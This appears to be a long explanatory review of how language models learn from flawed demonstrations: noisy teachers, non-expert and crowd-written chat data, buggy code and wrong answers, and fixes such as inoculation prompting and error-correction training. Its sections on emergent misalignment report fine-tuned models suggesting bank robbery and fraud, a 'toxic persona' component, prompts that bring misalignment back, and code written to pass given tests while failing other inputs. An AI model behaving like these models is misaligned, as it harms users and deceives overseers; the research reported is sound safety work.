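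The likely reason is that a student that imitates a noisy teacher learns to reproduce the noise. If it samples at temperature 1, it writes a wrong total about 17% of the time, much as the teacher does, and carries the error into its later working. A greedy student writes the most likely total, which is the right one once it has learned that step, so it starts the next step from correct working. Sampling at low temperatures did little harm, but higher temperatures hurt both NAIL variants.

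The test is deliberately harsh. After the student's first wrong total, the teacher's feedback is random too, whereas a real teacher could often still say something useful about flawed work. SFT worked better in shorter or less noisy versions of the task, and a little noise sometimes even improved its results, perhaps by exposing the model to a wider range of situations.

The second task used GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The teacher was a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters. The student was a Gemma 3 model with 270 million parameters, and it solved 9.1% of the problems before training. The researchers made the teacher noisy by raising its sampling temperature from 1 to 4, which cut its accuracy from 59.9% to zero.

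Raising the sampling temperature doesn't change what the teacher has learned. Suppose the right next token has a probability of 99.9%, and 100,000 other tokens share the remaining 0.1% equally. At temperature 4, the right token is still about 100 times as likely as any other, but the teacher picks it only about once in a thousand tries, so the text turns into gibberish.

With the teacher at temperature 1, every form of on-policy training beat SFT, and the best versions reached about 40%. At temperature 4, SFT and the standard on-policy versions scored around zero, worse than the untrained student. The NAIL variant that uses the formula above still improved on the student's original 9.1%. According to the study's appendix, the other variant improved too, but the main text reports an improvement only for the first. The student can learn something from a teacher whose complete answers are all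 wrong, though the noise limited how much it improved.

### Why the chess models got away with recordings

The chess models outplayed the people they copied, even though they learned only from recordings and their games lasted dozens of moves. One reason is that a blunder in chess rarely makes the rest of the game useless as an example. A player who has lost a knight still tries to make sensible moves, and a model can learn from those moves. In the chain and the corrupted sums, everything after the first mistake is useless. Human demonstrations probably resemble chess more often than the chain, but a long calculation in which every line depends on the one before can come close to the worst case.

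The proofs also make different assumptions about the data. Zhang and colleagues treat each position as a separate question, with unlimited examples and an answer from every player, so their proof doesn't depend on the length of the game. They acknowledge that real games don't meet this condition, because most positions after about move 15 occur only once. The network therefore has to pool votes from similar positions. Sriraman and colleagues count how many recordings a student needs, and their lower bound applies to tasks where the student can't learn anything about the next situation from what happens in the current one.

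The standard of success also differs. The chess models only had to beat the best of a group of weak players, while the student in the theorem has to match a teacher who makes no mistakes. In the 31-step chain, a clone run at low temperature would get through the first 30 steps every time, which the noisy teacher manages about once in 808 attempts. But the clone would have learned little about what to do at the last step, so it would fail the theorem's test despite getting much further than its teacher.

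Neither low temperature nor on-policy distillation helps against shared errors. Low temperature fails for the same reason as with the 100 writers. In on-policy distillation, a teacher who gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time will also give it when assessing the student's own work, and asking the teacher more often only makes that answer look better supported.

Low temperature also hides how close the vote was. At a temperature of 0.001, the model plays a shared blunder practically every time, whether 55% or 99% of the players made it. Its probabilities at temperature 1 still show the disagreement, but someone who sees only the chosen move can't tell that nearly half the players would have played something else.

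## Chat answers written by hired non-experts

No program can reliably score a paragraph about tax law the way a chess engine can score every move a weak player makes. Developers who collect example answers for chat models therefore depend heavily on whom they recruit and what they tell the writers to do when unsure. In four collections from 2022 and 2023, OpenAI and Meta paid outside writers, Databricks asked its own employees, and the OpenAssistant project relied on volunteers.

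### Who wrote the answers

InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, learned from about 40 contractors. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI chose them, using criteria that did not test knowledge of a subject. Candidates had to flag sensitive text and rank model outputs much as the researchers did, with a rough cut-off of 75% agreement. Their replies to sensitive prompts had to score about 6 out of 7 on average. They also named the topics and cultural groups for which they could recognise sensitive speech.

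Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, about nine in ten had a university degree and none had a doctorate. The contractors' instructions for producing training data put helpfulness above truthfulness. OpenAI generally told them to skip evaluations that needed expertise they lacked, but this rule didn't cover writing answers.

The contractors wrote about 89% of the 12,725 training prompts themselves, and half of their answers to those prompts were 18 tokens or shorter. This made skill selection possible, in which people write mostly about what they know.

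In March and April 2023, the software company Databricks collected about 15,000 prompts and answers from nearly 5,000 employees in 40 countries to train Dolly 2.0. Willison's *Free Dolly* describes the model as an upgrade of Pythia, an open 12-billion-parameter model. The company's chief executive acknowledged in Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023) that the group was mostly male and included "very few doctors, very few musicians".

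Databricks held a contest to encourage employees to take part. According to Search Engine Journal, it asked them to pick only questions they could reasonably expect to answer correctly. Writers therefore had to judge their own competence, which should keep out answers on subjects they know they don't understand, but not answers based on misconceptions. Databricks also told contributors not to use generative AI or any website except Wikipedia, which it allowed for some types of task.

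*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a much larger project, in which over 13,500 volunteers wrote 161,443 messages in 35 languages, about 70,000 of them as the assistant. A small number of very active people wrote a significant share. The main quality controls came after messages were submitted. Other volunteers rated and ranked them, good ratings earned points, and moderators reviewed the messages that people had flagged.

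The project's rules about uncertainty were the most detailed of the four. Writers were to present only information that credible sources had verified, and tell the user when something was unverified. Raters were to check facts and skip any reply they couldn't assess. They were to rank an admission of ignorance below a correct reply but above an incorrect one.

For Llama 2, Meta bought 27,540 example answers through outside vendors. According to its technical report, *Llama 2* (2023), the company asked for answers that were informative, truthful, relevant, clear and harmless, with harmlessness taking priority. Meta had started with public datasets, but its results improved when it set aside millions of third-party examples and used the smaller vendor-written set instead. It also noticed that answers from different vendors led to markedly different models.

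### Hedging by topic

A writer who follows OpenAssistant's rule about unverified information hedges when unsure, so readers can take a hedge as a sign of the writer's uncertainty. Another rule requires a warning whenever a question concerns a high-risk topic such as medicine or law, however sure the writer is. The reply must say that the assistant is a language model that can be wrong, and that the user should consult a professional before acting.

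A physician and a layperson who both follow this rule add the same warning, whether or not their answers are right. A perfect clone would learn to add the warning to medical answers, but the warning would not help a user tell a correct dose from a wrong one. It may still be good advice, since it sends people to someone who can check.

The project also automatically removed messages containing phrases such as "as a large language model", to filter out text that volunteers had copied from ChatGPT. A conscientious volunteer could easily have used nearly those words in the required warning. Kilcher and colleagues don't report how often the filter deleted such warnings, but any deletions would have taken honest statements of doubt out of the training data.

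InstructGPT's hedging seems to have come largely from the people who ranked answers. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the finished model replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately, and listed factors such as the cannonball's density. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happens partly because OpenAI had instructed its contractors to reward humility about what one knows. The contractors may have favoured answers that hedged, and this preference carried over into the next stage of training.

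The finished model could also answer nonsensical questions cautiously without challenging their false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it attributed several theories to unnamed experts and added that no hard scientific evidence supported them. Ouyang and colleagues think this happened because few training prompts contained false premises.

### InstructGPT before and after the rankings

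To train InstructGPT, OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on the contractors' answers, which produced an SFT model. Contractors then ranked several model answers to each prompt, and OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to predict their rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make the SFT model more likely to give answers that the reward model scored highly.

The first two rows of the table come from OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) and combine models of several sizes. The last two come from Ouyang and colleagues and cover only the largest model, which has 175 billion parameters.

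| | GPT-3 | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts when the prompt supplied the information | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Score on TruthfulQA | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |
| Largest model: true answers on TruthfulQA | 28.4% | 51.5% | 71.2% |
| Largest model: answers both true and informative | 25.1% | 27.1% | 68.9% |

(Ouyang and colleagues give 21% for the finished model's rate of invented facts, not the 17.2% in OpenAI's chart.)

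The first row covers tasks such as summarising, where everything the answer needs is in the prompt. A writer doesn't have to know medicine to summarise a medical article without adding to it. On these tasks the contractors were probably competent demonstrators, and the model that only imitated them invented facts least often. Reinforcement learning more than doubled the rate of invented facts. The rankings may have rewarded fuller answers, since contractors put helpfulness first, and a fuller answer has more room for errors.

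TruthfulQA is a much harder test of non-expert writers. Its 817 questions cover health, law, finance and other subjects, and its designers chose questions that many people answer wrongly because they share a misconception. The model trained only by imitation had a slightly lower combined score than GPT-3, and the score improved with reinforcement learning.

For the largest model, the share of true answers rose by 23 points after SFT, but the share that were both true and informative rose by only two. A reply such as "I have no comment" counts as true but not informative. Nearly half of the SFT model's true answers were uninformative, compared with about one in eight of GPT-3's.

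The same pattern holds across model sizes. After training on the contractors' answers, the SFT models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters gave true answers 32.4%, 43.6% and 51.5% of the time, but the share of all answers that were both true and informative stayed between 25% and 27%.

On these questions the SFT model became more noncommittal, so it did not simply pick up a confident manner without the knowledge. The last two rows come from automatic scoring. When people judged the answers, Ouyang and colleagues found that the models trained with reinforcement learning were slightly but significantly more truthful and informative than GPT-3.

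According to OpenAI, fine-tuning mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had and is a poor way to teach it new ones, which helps explain why the contractors' limited knowledge did so little visible damage. Fine-tuning the largest model on their answers took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation, about 0.13% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3's original training. If most of the model's knowledge comes from pretraining, the contractors mainly affect which parts of it the model uses and how it phrases them, though their wrong answers can still do harm.

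OpenAI trained its SFT models for 16 passes through the data because human ratings kept improving, even though the loss on held-out demonstrations began to worsen after one pass. In robotics, Mandlekar and colleagues likewise found that the loss on held-out demonstrations was a poor guide to how often a robot policy succeeded.

### Answers that people prefer

Dolly and the OpenAssistant models had no comparable breakdown by stage, but they provide some evidence of what models learn from answers written by employees and volunteers. Databricks reports that Dolly 2.0 lacked some abilities, such as writing well-formatted letters, that "the original model" (apparently the first Dolly) had.

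OpenAssistant's volunteers ranked competing replies to the same prompt, and a program merged their rankings with a voting method called ranked pairs. The method counts how many people prefer each reply to each of the others. It then accepts these results in order, from the most lopsided to the closest, and skips any that would contradict those already accepted. If two people rank three replies A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C, the merged order is A, B, C.

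Kilcher and colleagues trained one model, based on Falcon 40B, only on the conversations placed highest in the merged rankings. As with graded robot demonstrations, this filtering removes only the errors that most raters recognise.

| Model | Elo rating | OpenAI Evals | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1110 | 0.87 | 72% |
| Falcon 40B, top-ranked OpenAssistant conversations | 1192 | 0.26 | 9% |
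| Falcon 40B, OpenAssistant and other datasets | 1053 | 0.44 | 13% |

An Elo rating summarises head-to-head comparisons of answers. The Falcon model's rating is 82 points higher than ChatGPT's, so by the usual formula it would win about 62% of comparisons between the two. Yet it solved far fewer programming problems and did much worse on OpenAI Evals, a collection of tests. When Kilcher and colleagues mixed in other instruction datasets, the model's Elo rating fell, but it did better on both tests.

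These results come closer than InstructGPT's to showing that a model can have a good manner without the competence to match. They don't show that the volunteers caused the weakness, because the table has no programming score for Falcon before fine-tuning, and Falcon may never have been good at programming. Kilcher and colleagues also say the conflicting rankings may mean that automatic evaluations don't suit language models well.

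Training on the volunteers' answers did not noticeably erase what the models already knew. On seven standard language and common-sense tests, Falcon's average rose from 72.3 to 74.0 after training on the top-ranked conversations. Pythia's average was 60.3 both before and after, although the paper describes the gains as consistent.

### From writing to comparing

Meta checked its vendors' work by comparing 180 handwritten answers with answers from the model it had trained on such data. The researchers were surprised that the model's answers were often as good. They concluded that annotators' time would be better spent comparing answers than writing more.

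The model could have matched its writers either because it had learned things in pretraining that they didn't know, or because imitation averaged out their scattered errors, as it did for the chess players. *Llama 2* gives no scores for its manual check of 180 examples, and such a check can't show which explanation is right. It also can't show that the answers on specialist subjects were correct unless the inspectors knew those subjects.

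Meta then collected about 1.4 million comparisons. An annotator wrote a prompt, read two answers from different versions of the model, chose one and said how much better it was. Meta trained a reward model to predict the choices, as with InstructGPT. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 80.7% when annotators had called one answer significantly better, and 54.7%, barely above chance, when they saw a negligible difference or were unsure.

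Meta then used the reward model to make new demonstrations. For each prompt, it drew several answers from its latest model, kept the one the reward model scored highest and fine-tuned on it. This is still behaviour cloning, but the demonstrator is now the model itself. Smaller versions of Llama 2 learned from answers generated by the largest one. The hired people no longer wrote the answers, but their judgement still determined, through the reward model, which ones were imitated.

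Choosing the better of two answers can take less skill than writing one. Someone who can't write a clear explanation of inflation may still recognise the clearer of two. But someone who doesn't know the right dose of a drug is likely to choose the answer that sounds better. In a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman said that this kind of training relies on human approval, which tends to follow "what's convincing, what sounds right". He added that the people who label answers may lack the information to check a claim and were struggling to keep up with the models.

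Llama 2's chat models did better than their pretrained versions on TruthfulQA. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 33% to 57% for the smallest model and from 50% to 64% for the largest, and nearly all the answers stayed informative. The chat models had gone through both imitation and training on comparisons, so we can't tell from these figures which stage helped. InstructGPT's results suggest that most of the improvement came from the comparisons.

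*Llama 2* also reports a contrasting result for another developer's model, the 7-billion-parameter Falcon. After instruction training, the share of its answers that were true rose from 29% to 41%, but the share that were informative fell from 96% to 86%. The share that were both rose only from 26% to 28%. InstructGPT showed a similar pattern after SFT.

### Workers who paste in a model's text

An answer from a hired writer may not be the writer's own work. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, one dollar per summary to summarise abstracts from a medical journal in about 100 words. They collected 46 summaries from 44 workers around 1 June 2023 and recorded the workers' keystrokes, including when they pasted text.

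To identify machine-written summaries, the researchers trained a classifier on human summaries from an earlier study and on summaries they had generated with ChatGPT. It classified 97% to 99% of held-out examples correctly. It rated 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) as more likely synthetic than not, and 15 (33%) as at least 98% likely to be synthetic.

The keystrokes supported this estimate. The stricter classifier flagged none of the five summaries that workers typed without pasting. Pasting alone proves little, because many workers copied passages from the abstract. But the classifier flagged 10 of the 13 pasted summaries that had less than 10% overlap with the abstract.

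The sample was small, and summarising is easy for a language model and tedious for a person. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), a larger follow-up, found similar results. It gave 168 workers on another platform, Prolific, the same kind of task in July 2023 and estimated that 33% to 35% of the summaries were synthetic. The classifier flagged 55% of summaries by workers who had pasted text and 9% of summaries by workers who had not.

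Neither study covered example answers for chat models, so these rates don't apply directly to Dolly, OpenAssistant or Llama 2. The temptation was similar, though, so Databricks forbade generative AI, and OpenAssistant banned users it caught pasting from ChatGPT and deleted their contributions. Searching for tell-tale phrases misses anyone who removed them, and Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that these measures can't have caught everything.

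Pasting answers from a chatbot changes whose competence the new model copies, and it can also turn scattered errors into shared ones. Suppose again that 100 people answer a question, each with a 40% chance of getting it right, and that their mistakes are scattered. Now suppose 33 of them paste the same wrong answer from a chatbot. Only about 27 of the other 67 answer correctly, so the chatbot's answer is the most common. A clone that always gives its most likely answer is now wrong, although it would have been right without the pasting.

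When the chatbot is right, pasting gives the correct answer about 60 votes instead of 40. Pasting may therefore raise the average quality of the data even as it makes the remaining errors harder to remove. The classifier's success suggests that the assumption of near-identical answers is plausible, at least for style. Veselovsky and colleagues attribute that success to a lack of diversity in ChatGPT's summaries, which made them recognisable even when the classifier had never seen the abstracts being summarised.

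### What a test of expertise would hold fixed

None of these results isolates the effect of the writers' expertise. Meta's observation about vendors comes closest, but vendors may differ in pay, instructions, checking and the amount of pasted text as well as in expertise. The four collections also used different base models, and InstructGPT and Llama 2 achieved their best results after further training on comparisons.

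In a controlled test, experts and non-experts would answer the same questions for the same pay, with the same access to references and no access to chatbots. The two sets would contain the same number of answers and have the same total length. Researchers would then fine-tune copies of one base model on each set, without any later training on comparisons. Several runs per set would show how much the results vary by chance. As with robot demonstrations, the graders would have to be competent, so specialists would grade the results without knowing which model had produced each answer.

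Writing style would be the hardest variable to control. Experts may write longer answers, use more technical terms and hedge in different places than non-experts, and a model could learn any of these habits without learning any facts. One solution is to add two training sets to the original two, with editors rewriting the experts' claims in the non-experts' style and the non-experts' claims in the experts' style. If the model's accuracy depended on who supplied the claims and its stated confidence depended on whose style was used, the experiment would show that a model can learn an expert's style without the expert's knowledge.

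The test would also need to record how many wrong answers the non-experts shared, because their average accuracy alone would not predict what the model learns.

Finally, the base model would have to already know a similar proportion of the facts in each set. Expert answers probably contain more facts that are new to it. Lin, Gao and colleagues found in *FLAME* that fine-tuning on more factual responses does not necessarily make a model more factual, in part because unfamiliar facts can lead it to make up others. Without this control, a test could show no benefit from expert writers even if their answers were better.

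## Training on wrong answers and buggy code

Nobody counted the wrong answers in the chat collections, so it is hard to tell which of a model's mistakes came from its demonstrators. Researchers can avoid this problem by using demonstrations they know are wrong. An early test of this kind used Codex, which OpenAI built by fine-tuning GPT on public code from GitHub.

### Codex and buggy prompts

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes an experiment with Codex on HumanEval, a set of problems in which the model reads a short description of a function and writes the code, which automatic tests then check. For 30 of the problems, the researchers wrote solutions with a subtle bug, such as a count that is off by one. Code like this often gives the wrong result without an error message. Codex then attempted 158 problems, each with a prompt that contained three correct examples,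 three buggy examples, or no examples.

Codex wrote worse code when its prompt contained buggy examples than when it contained correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Telling it to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little.

Codex received no further training, so the buggy examples can't have damaged what it had learned. The researchers suggest that Codex is better described as trying to continue the prompt in the style of its training data than as trying to help the user.

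A small calculation shows why a good clone would behave this way. Suppose half of all programmers are careful and leave a bug in 5% of their solutions, while the other half are careless and leave one in 50%. Three buggy solutions in a row are $(0.50/0.05)^3 = 1{,}000$ times as likely to come from a careless programmer as from a careful one. A perfect clone that has just read them will put a bug in its next solution about 50% of the time, compared with about 11% after three correct solutions and 27.5% with no examples. Codex also performed significantly below its ability without examples. Larger models are presumably better at distinguishing the two kinds of programmer, which would explain why the gap grew.

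The bugs might instead have made Codex perform worse because they were unfamiliar. The researchers think this probably didn't matter much, since such bugs are common on GitHub.

Two more recent studies offer only indirect evidence, since neither repeats the Codex test. *From Harm to Help* (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. When a worked example in the prompt resembled the question, the models sometimes copied its steps and even its conclusion. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted errors into the answers of 14 chat models and had the models continue. They often continued from errors that they could correct in a user's message. Reasoning models showed little of this weakness. Together, the studies suggest that ordinary chat models still tend to continue from errors and that training on reasoning reduces this tendency.

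### Bad advice and its spread

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they named emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training on bad advice has the same effect.

The OpenAI team had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to them. An obviously wrong answer might be advice never to see a doctor, while the subtly wrong ones contained more technical detail. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and gave each copy 44 prompts on varied subjects. They counted a response as misaligned if it showed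 an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

Every set of wrong answers produced misaligned models, and the sets of correct answers did not. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. Part of the difference may come from grading, because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd or satirical answers, which the grader counted as incoherent. Models trained on subtle errors were less likely to recommend something illegal, but they were no safer overall. Subtle errors are also the ones a non-expert checker is most likely to miss.

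Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and wrong answers, keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but for code it took 75%. They warn that smaller shares might also cause misalignment.

### What kind of author gives such answers

A language model fine-tuned on wrong answers about brake pads can go on to recommend robbing a bank, even though nothing in those answers recommends it. Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, including villains. Fine-tuning on wrong answers makes some of these characters more active, because that raises the probability of the wrong answers and so lowers the loss. The model then shows those characters' other habits too. This explanation resembles the guess about the careless programmer, except that training makes the change last beyond a single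 prompt.

The researchers looked for such characters with a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal activity into components that people can try to interpret. One component, which they call the "toxic persona", responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. The component became more active even when only 5% of the training answers were wrong, a level at which the 44 prompts did not yet reveal any misalignment.

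Other components respond to sarcasm. Strengthening one of them produced factual errors, while strengthening the toxic persona led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors. Being wrong and being malicious therefore seem to be partly separate inside the model, even though training on wrong answers can produce both.

A control experiment by Betley and colleagues is also evidence that the apparent motive matters. They kept the same insecure code but had the user request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on this version answered the standard test questions normally. However, changing the motive doesn't remove the problem completely. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that GPT-4.1 trained on the same data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions were presented as material for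 a class.

The misalignment was also quick to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a model that insecure code had made misaligned and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each. Afterwards, only one answer, an ambiguous one, still counted as misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned. So few examples could hardly have taught the model good behaviour from scratch, so it had probably kept the ability to behave well.

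### Mistakes that people made honestly

These wrong answers came from a model instructed to be wrong. People who lack competence usually try to be right, and their mistakes seem to have a different effect. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 vulnerable functions from real software projects and, separately, on about 5,000 poor answers to mathematics questions. The models soon became incoherent, and some of their garbled responses counted as misaligned, but models trained on good human work did almost as badly. Among the models that were still coherent, misalignment was below 1%. The toxic persona was also not very active after training on human data. The researchers conclude that the misaligned responses are probably a different effect from emergent misalignment, though they don't rule out that human data can cause emergent misalignment too.

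Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar contrast in four open models. They traced the persona components to web documents about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on those human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers with the same content did. The format may matter, since a chat model's replies look more like answers than stories. But format can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's human mathematics data also consisted of answers to questions.

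Perhaps it also matters how consistently an author is wrong. A layperson who gets 40% of medical questions wrong has about one chance in 10,000 of getting ten wrong in a row. Even if only one author in 1,000 gives wrong answers on purpose, and always does so, then after ten wrong answers in a row there is about a 90% chance that the author is doing it on purpose. Consistency can't fully explain the results either, because 25% wrong answers were enough in health. The polished style of the synthetic answers may also have suggested an author who knew better.

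This is fairly reassuring for developers who hire non-experts. The model may still learn the writers' wrong answers, but it seems much less likely to become broadly malicious.

### Reasoning traces with wrong answers

In another experiment, training on wrong demonstrations improved a model. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter chat model Qwen2.5 on reasoning traces written by QwQ, a reasoning model. These traces are long solutions that include false starts, checks and changes of approach. One training set contained 4,618 traces that reached the right answer, and another had about as many that reached a wrong one. The researchers also damaged the correct traces in various ways. The table gives the average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks.

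| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Correct, with 70% of digits randomised | 62.0% |
| Correct, with all digits randomised | 2.7% |
| Correct, with all steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| Correct, with all steps deleted but the final write-up kept | 49.5% |
| Correct, with all steps replaced by steps from other problems | 44.5% |

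Training on traces with wrong answers improved the model two-thirds as much as training on correct traces. Most of the gap comes from AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 problems, on which the model trained on correct traces solved three more problems than the one trained on wrong answers. The gap could easily be smaller or larger in another run.

The results for randomised digits are consistent with what scattered errors should produce. When 70% of digits are random, the right digit appears in 37% of places, because 30% are untouched and 7% are right by chance. Each wrong digit appears in only 7%. When all the digits are random, each appears 10% of the time, so the right one is no more common than the others.

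Breaking the order of the reasoning did more harm than most of the false content. After training on fully shuffled traces, the model began over 92% of its responses with words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. After training on traces with two-thirds of the steps deleted, it used such words 45 times as often as the original but scored only 53.5%, lower than before training. The model had learned a manner without the competence behind it, in this case careful self-doubt rather than confidence.

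Wrong mathematics answers also caused misalignment in OpenAI's tests, so the subject matter doesn't explain why Li and colleagues' results differ from OpenAI's. One difference is that Li and colleagues tested mathematical accuracy and did not check whether their models had become malicious.

The demonstrators' aims also differed. QwQ was trying to solve each problem, and its traces can contain many sound steps and useful checks even when the final answer is wrong, so a model that imitates them becomes a better solver. GPT-4o was trying to give bad advice, so the consistent pattern in its answers was the error. Giving OpenAI's 44 prompts to a model trained on traces of genuine but failed attempts would test this explanation.

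### Telling the model that the text is bad

In 2021, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* suggested labelling training code by quality, much as π0.7 later did with robot demonstrations. Tomasz Korbak and colleagues worked on this idea, known as conditional training, in 2023. They found that adding explanatory descriptions to text during pretraining can improve a model's later behaviour, a finding cited in *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025).

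In inoculation prompting, the developer trains the model on examples of bad behaviour with an added instruction that asks for that behaviour, then leaves the instruction out when using the model. In a simple demonstration, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish mathematics answers written in capital letters, each preceded by the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without that instruction, the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals.

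The researchers then put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every example of insecure code. The resulting model gave far fewer misaligned answers than one trained on the unchanged data. The same sentence worked for two other data sets that cause emergent misalignment. A similar-looking instruction that didn't mention the bad behaviour had no such effect.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad text less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model. The arithmetic of the loss supports this. A network gives each possible answer a score $z$ and converts the scores into probabilities. For an answer with probability $p$,

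$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z} = 1 - p.$$

If the model would normally give the bad answer a probability of 0.01, training pushes its score up with a strength of 0.99. If the instruction has already raised the probability to 0.60, the strength is only 0.40.

This method stopped the spread, but the models still wrote insecure code when the instruction was absent, perhaps because the instruction described malice rather than bad code. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) targeted the narrow habit directly. In one experiment, its training prompts asked for code that worked on the given test cases but failed on other inputs. In all four settings, models learned less of the unwanted behaviour without losing much of the desired ability. Like quality labels, this approach still requires someone to know what is wrong with the examples.

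The bad behaviour can also return. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction and then tested it with harmless instructions. The instruction "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought back misaligned answers, but not in the original model or one trained on secure code.

They also built a data set of trivia questions with confident, plainly wrong answers, and trained GPT-4.1 on it with an instruction to answer trivia incorrectly. When they repeated that instruction at test time, 21.6% of its responses to unrelated questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them.

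Diluting bad data with good data has a similar weakness. When 20% of the training examples contained insecure code and the rest were good chat answers, GPT-4o seemed well behaved on the standard questions, but 22.3% of its responses were misaligned when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. Some misalignment appeared in this format even with 5% insecure code. OpenAI's threshold of 75% for code therefore depends on asking questions that don't resemble the training data.

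Training on good answers afterwards worked better. After 10,000 good answers, the rate with the Python format was down to 0.41%, but this was still about ten times the rate without it. The models seem to have learned to associate some contexts with a bad author, much as Codex did with buggy examples.

### Mistakes shown with their corrections

A developer can also keep a mistake in the training data and show how to recover from it. Robotics researchers do this because a policy trained only on ideal driving hasn't learned how to return to the middle of the lane. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, using four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles.

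In the training data, 80% of the worked solutions were correct, and each of the rest had between one and four errors inserted. Each error was followed by a statement that the previous step was a mistake, and then by the correct step. The training loss excluded the errors, so the models learned to notice and fix them but not to produce them.

Accuracy on multiplication rose by less than 5 points. On Sudoku it rose by about 10 points for two of the models and not at all for the third. The models had learned to recognise the inserted errors but often missed errors that models make by themselves. On Sudoku, the Qwen model recognised 94% of inserted errors but only 8% of errors produced by a version of itself trained on correct solutions alone. On multiplication, it recognised 78% of such errors but corrected only 40%. It repeated the original mistake in a quarter of the cases it failed to correct.

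The inserted errors were realistic in kind. For multiplication, the error generator could reproduce at least 95% of the models' real errors exactly. The problem is probably where the errors occur. A random error is likely to land on a step that the model can do, whereas a real one occurs where the model gives the wrong step a substantial probability.

Tsui reports better results from 5,306 traces that reasoning models had written, with their own errors and corrections included. The study measures a model's "blind spot" as

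$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's own answer}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}.$$

The 14 chat models had an average blind spot of 64.5%. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the traces reduced its blind spot by 76%. On school mathematics problems, its blind spot fell from 97% to 35%, even though over 98% of the traces were not about mathematics, so the model had apparently learned a general habit of checking itself. Adding the word "Wait" after the error, without any training, reduced the chat models' blind spot by an average of 89%.

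This conflicts with Wu and colleagues' findings less than it seems to, because a habit of checking helps only when the model can recognise the mistake. Tsui's main measurements also use inserted errors, which the models often know how to correct. In a separate test with errors that models had made naturally, the models got the right answer in only 4% to 11% of cases when the error appeared in a user's message.

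Human writers rarely show themselves correcting mistakes in their demonstrations. Tsui counted words that can signal a correction, such as "Wait", "But" and "However", in training data and found that the median OpenAssistant example contained none. In two collections of reasoning traces, the medians were 30 and 170. Tsui attributes the difference to people's preference for polished answers, both when they write demonstrations and when they judge them.

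## Correct answers that the model does not know

A model can copy a demonstrator's confidence without the knowledge behind it, most clearly when a competent demonstrator relies on facts the model never learned. Suppose a physician answers a question correctly and without hedging. The answer would pass any fact-check, but the model can't connect it to the question. The easiest thing to copy is the confident way of answering, so the model can learn to make things up.

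### A guess in place of an observation

Leo Gao set out the general argument in 2021, in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*. Suppose the demonstrator and the model both see the situation $x$, but the demonstrator also knows some further fact $h$. The best possible clone has to average over what $h$ might be:

$$\pi(a\mid x)=\sum_h p(h\mid x)\,\pi^*(a\mid x,h).$$

Sampling from this sum is equivalent to guessing a value of $h$, with probability proportional to its plausibility, and then acting exactly as the demonstrator would if they knew that value.

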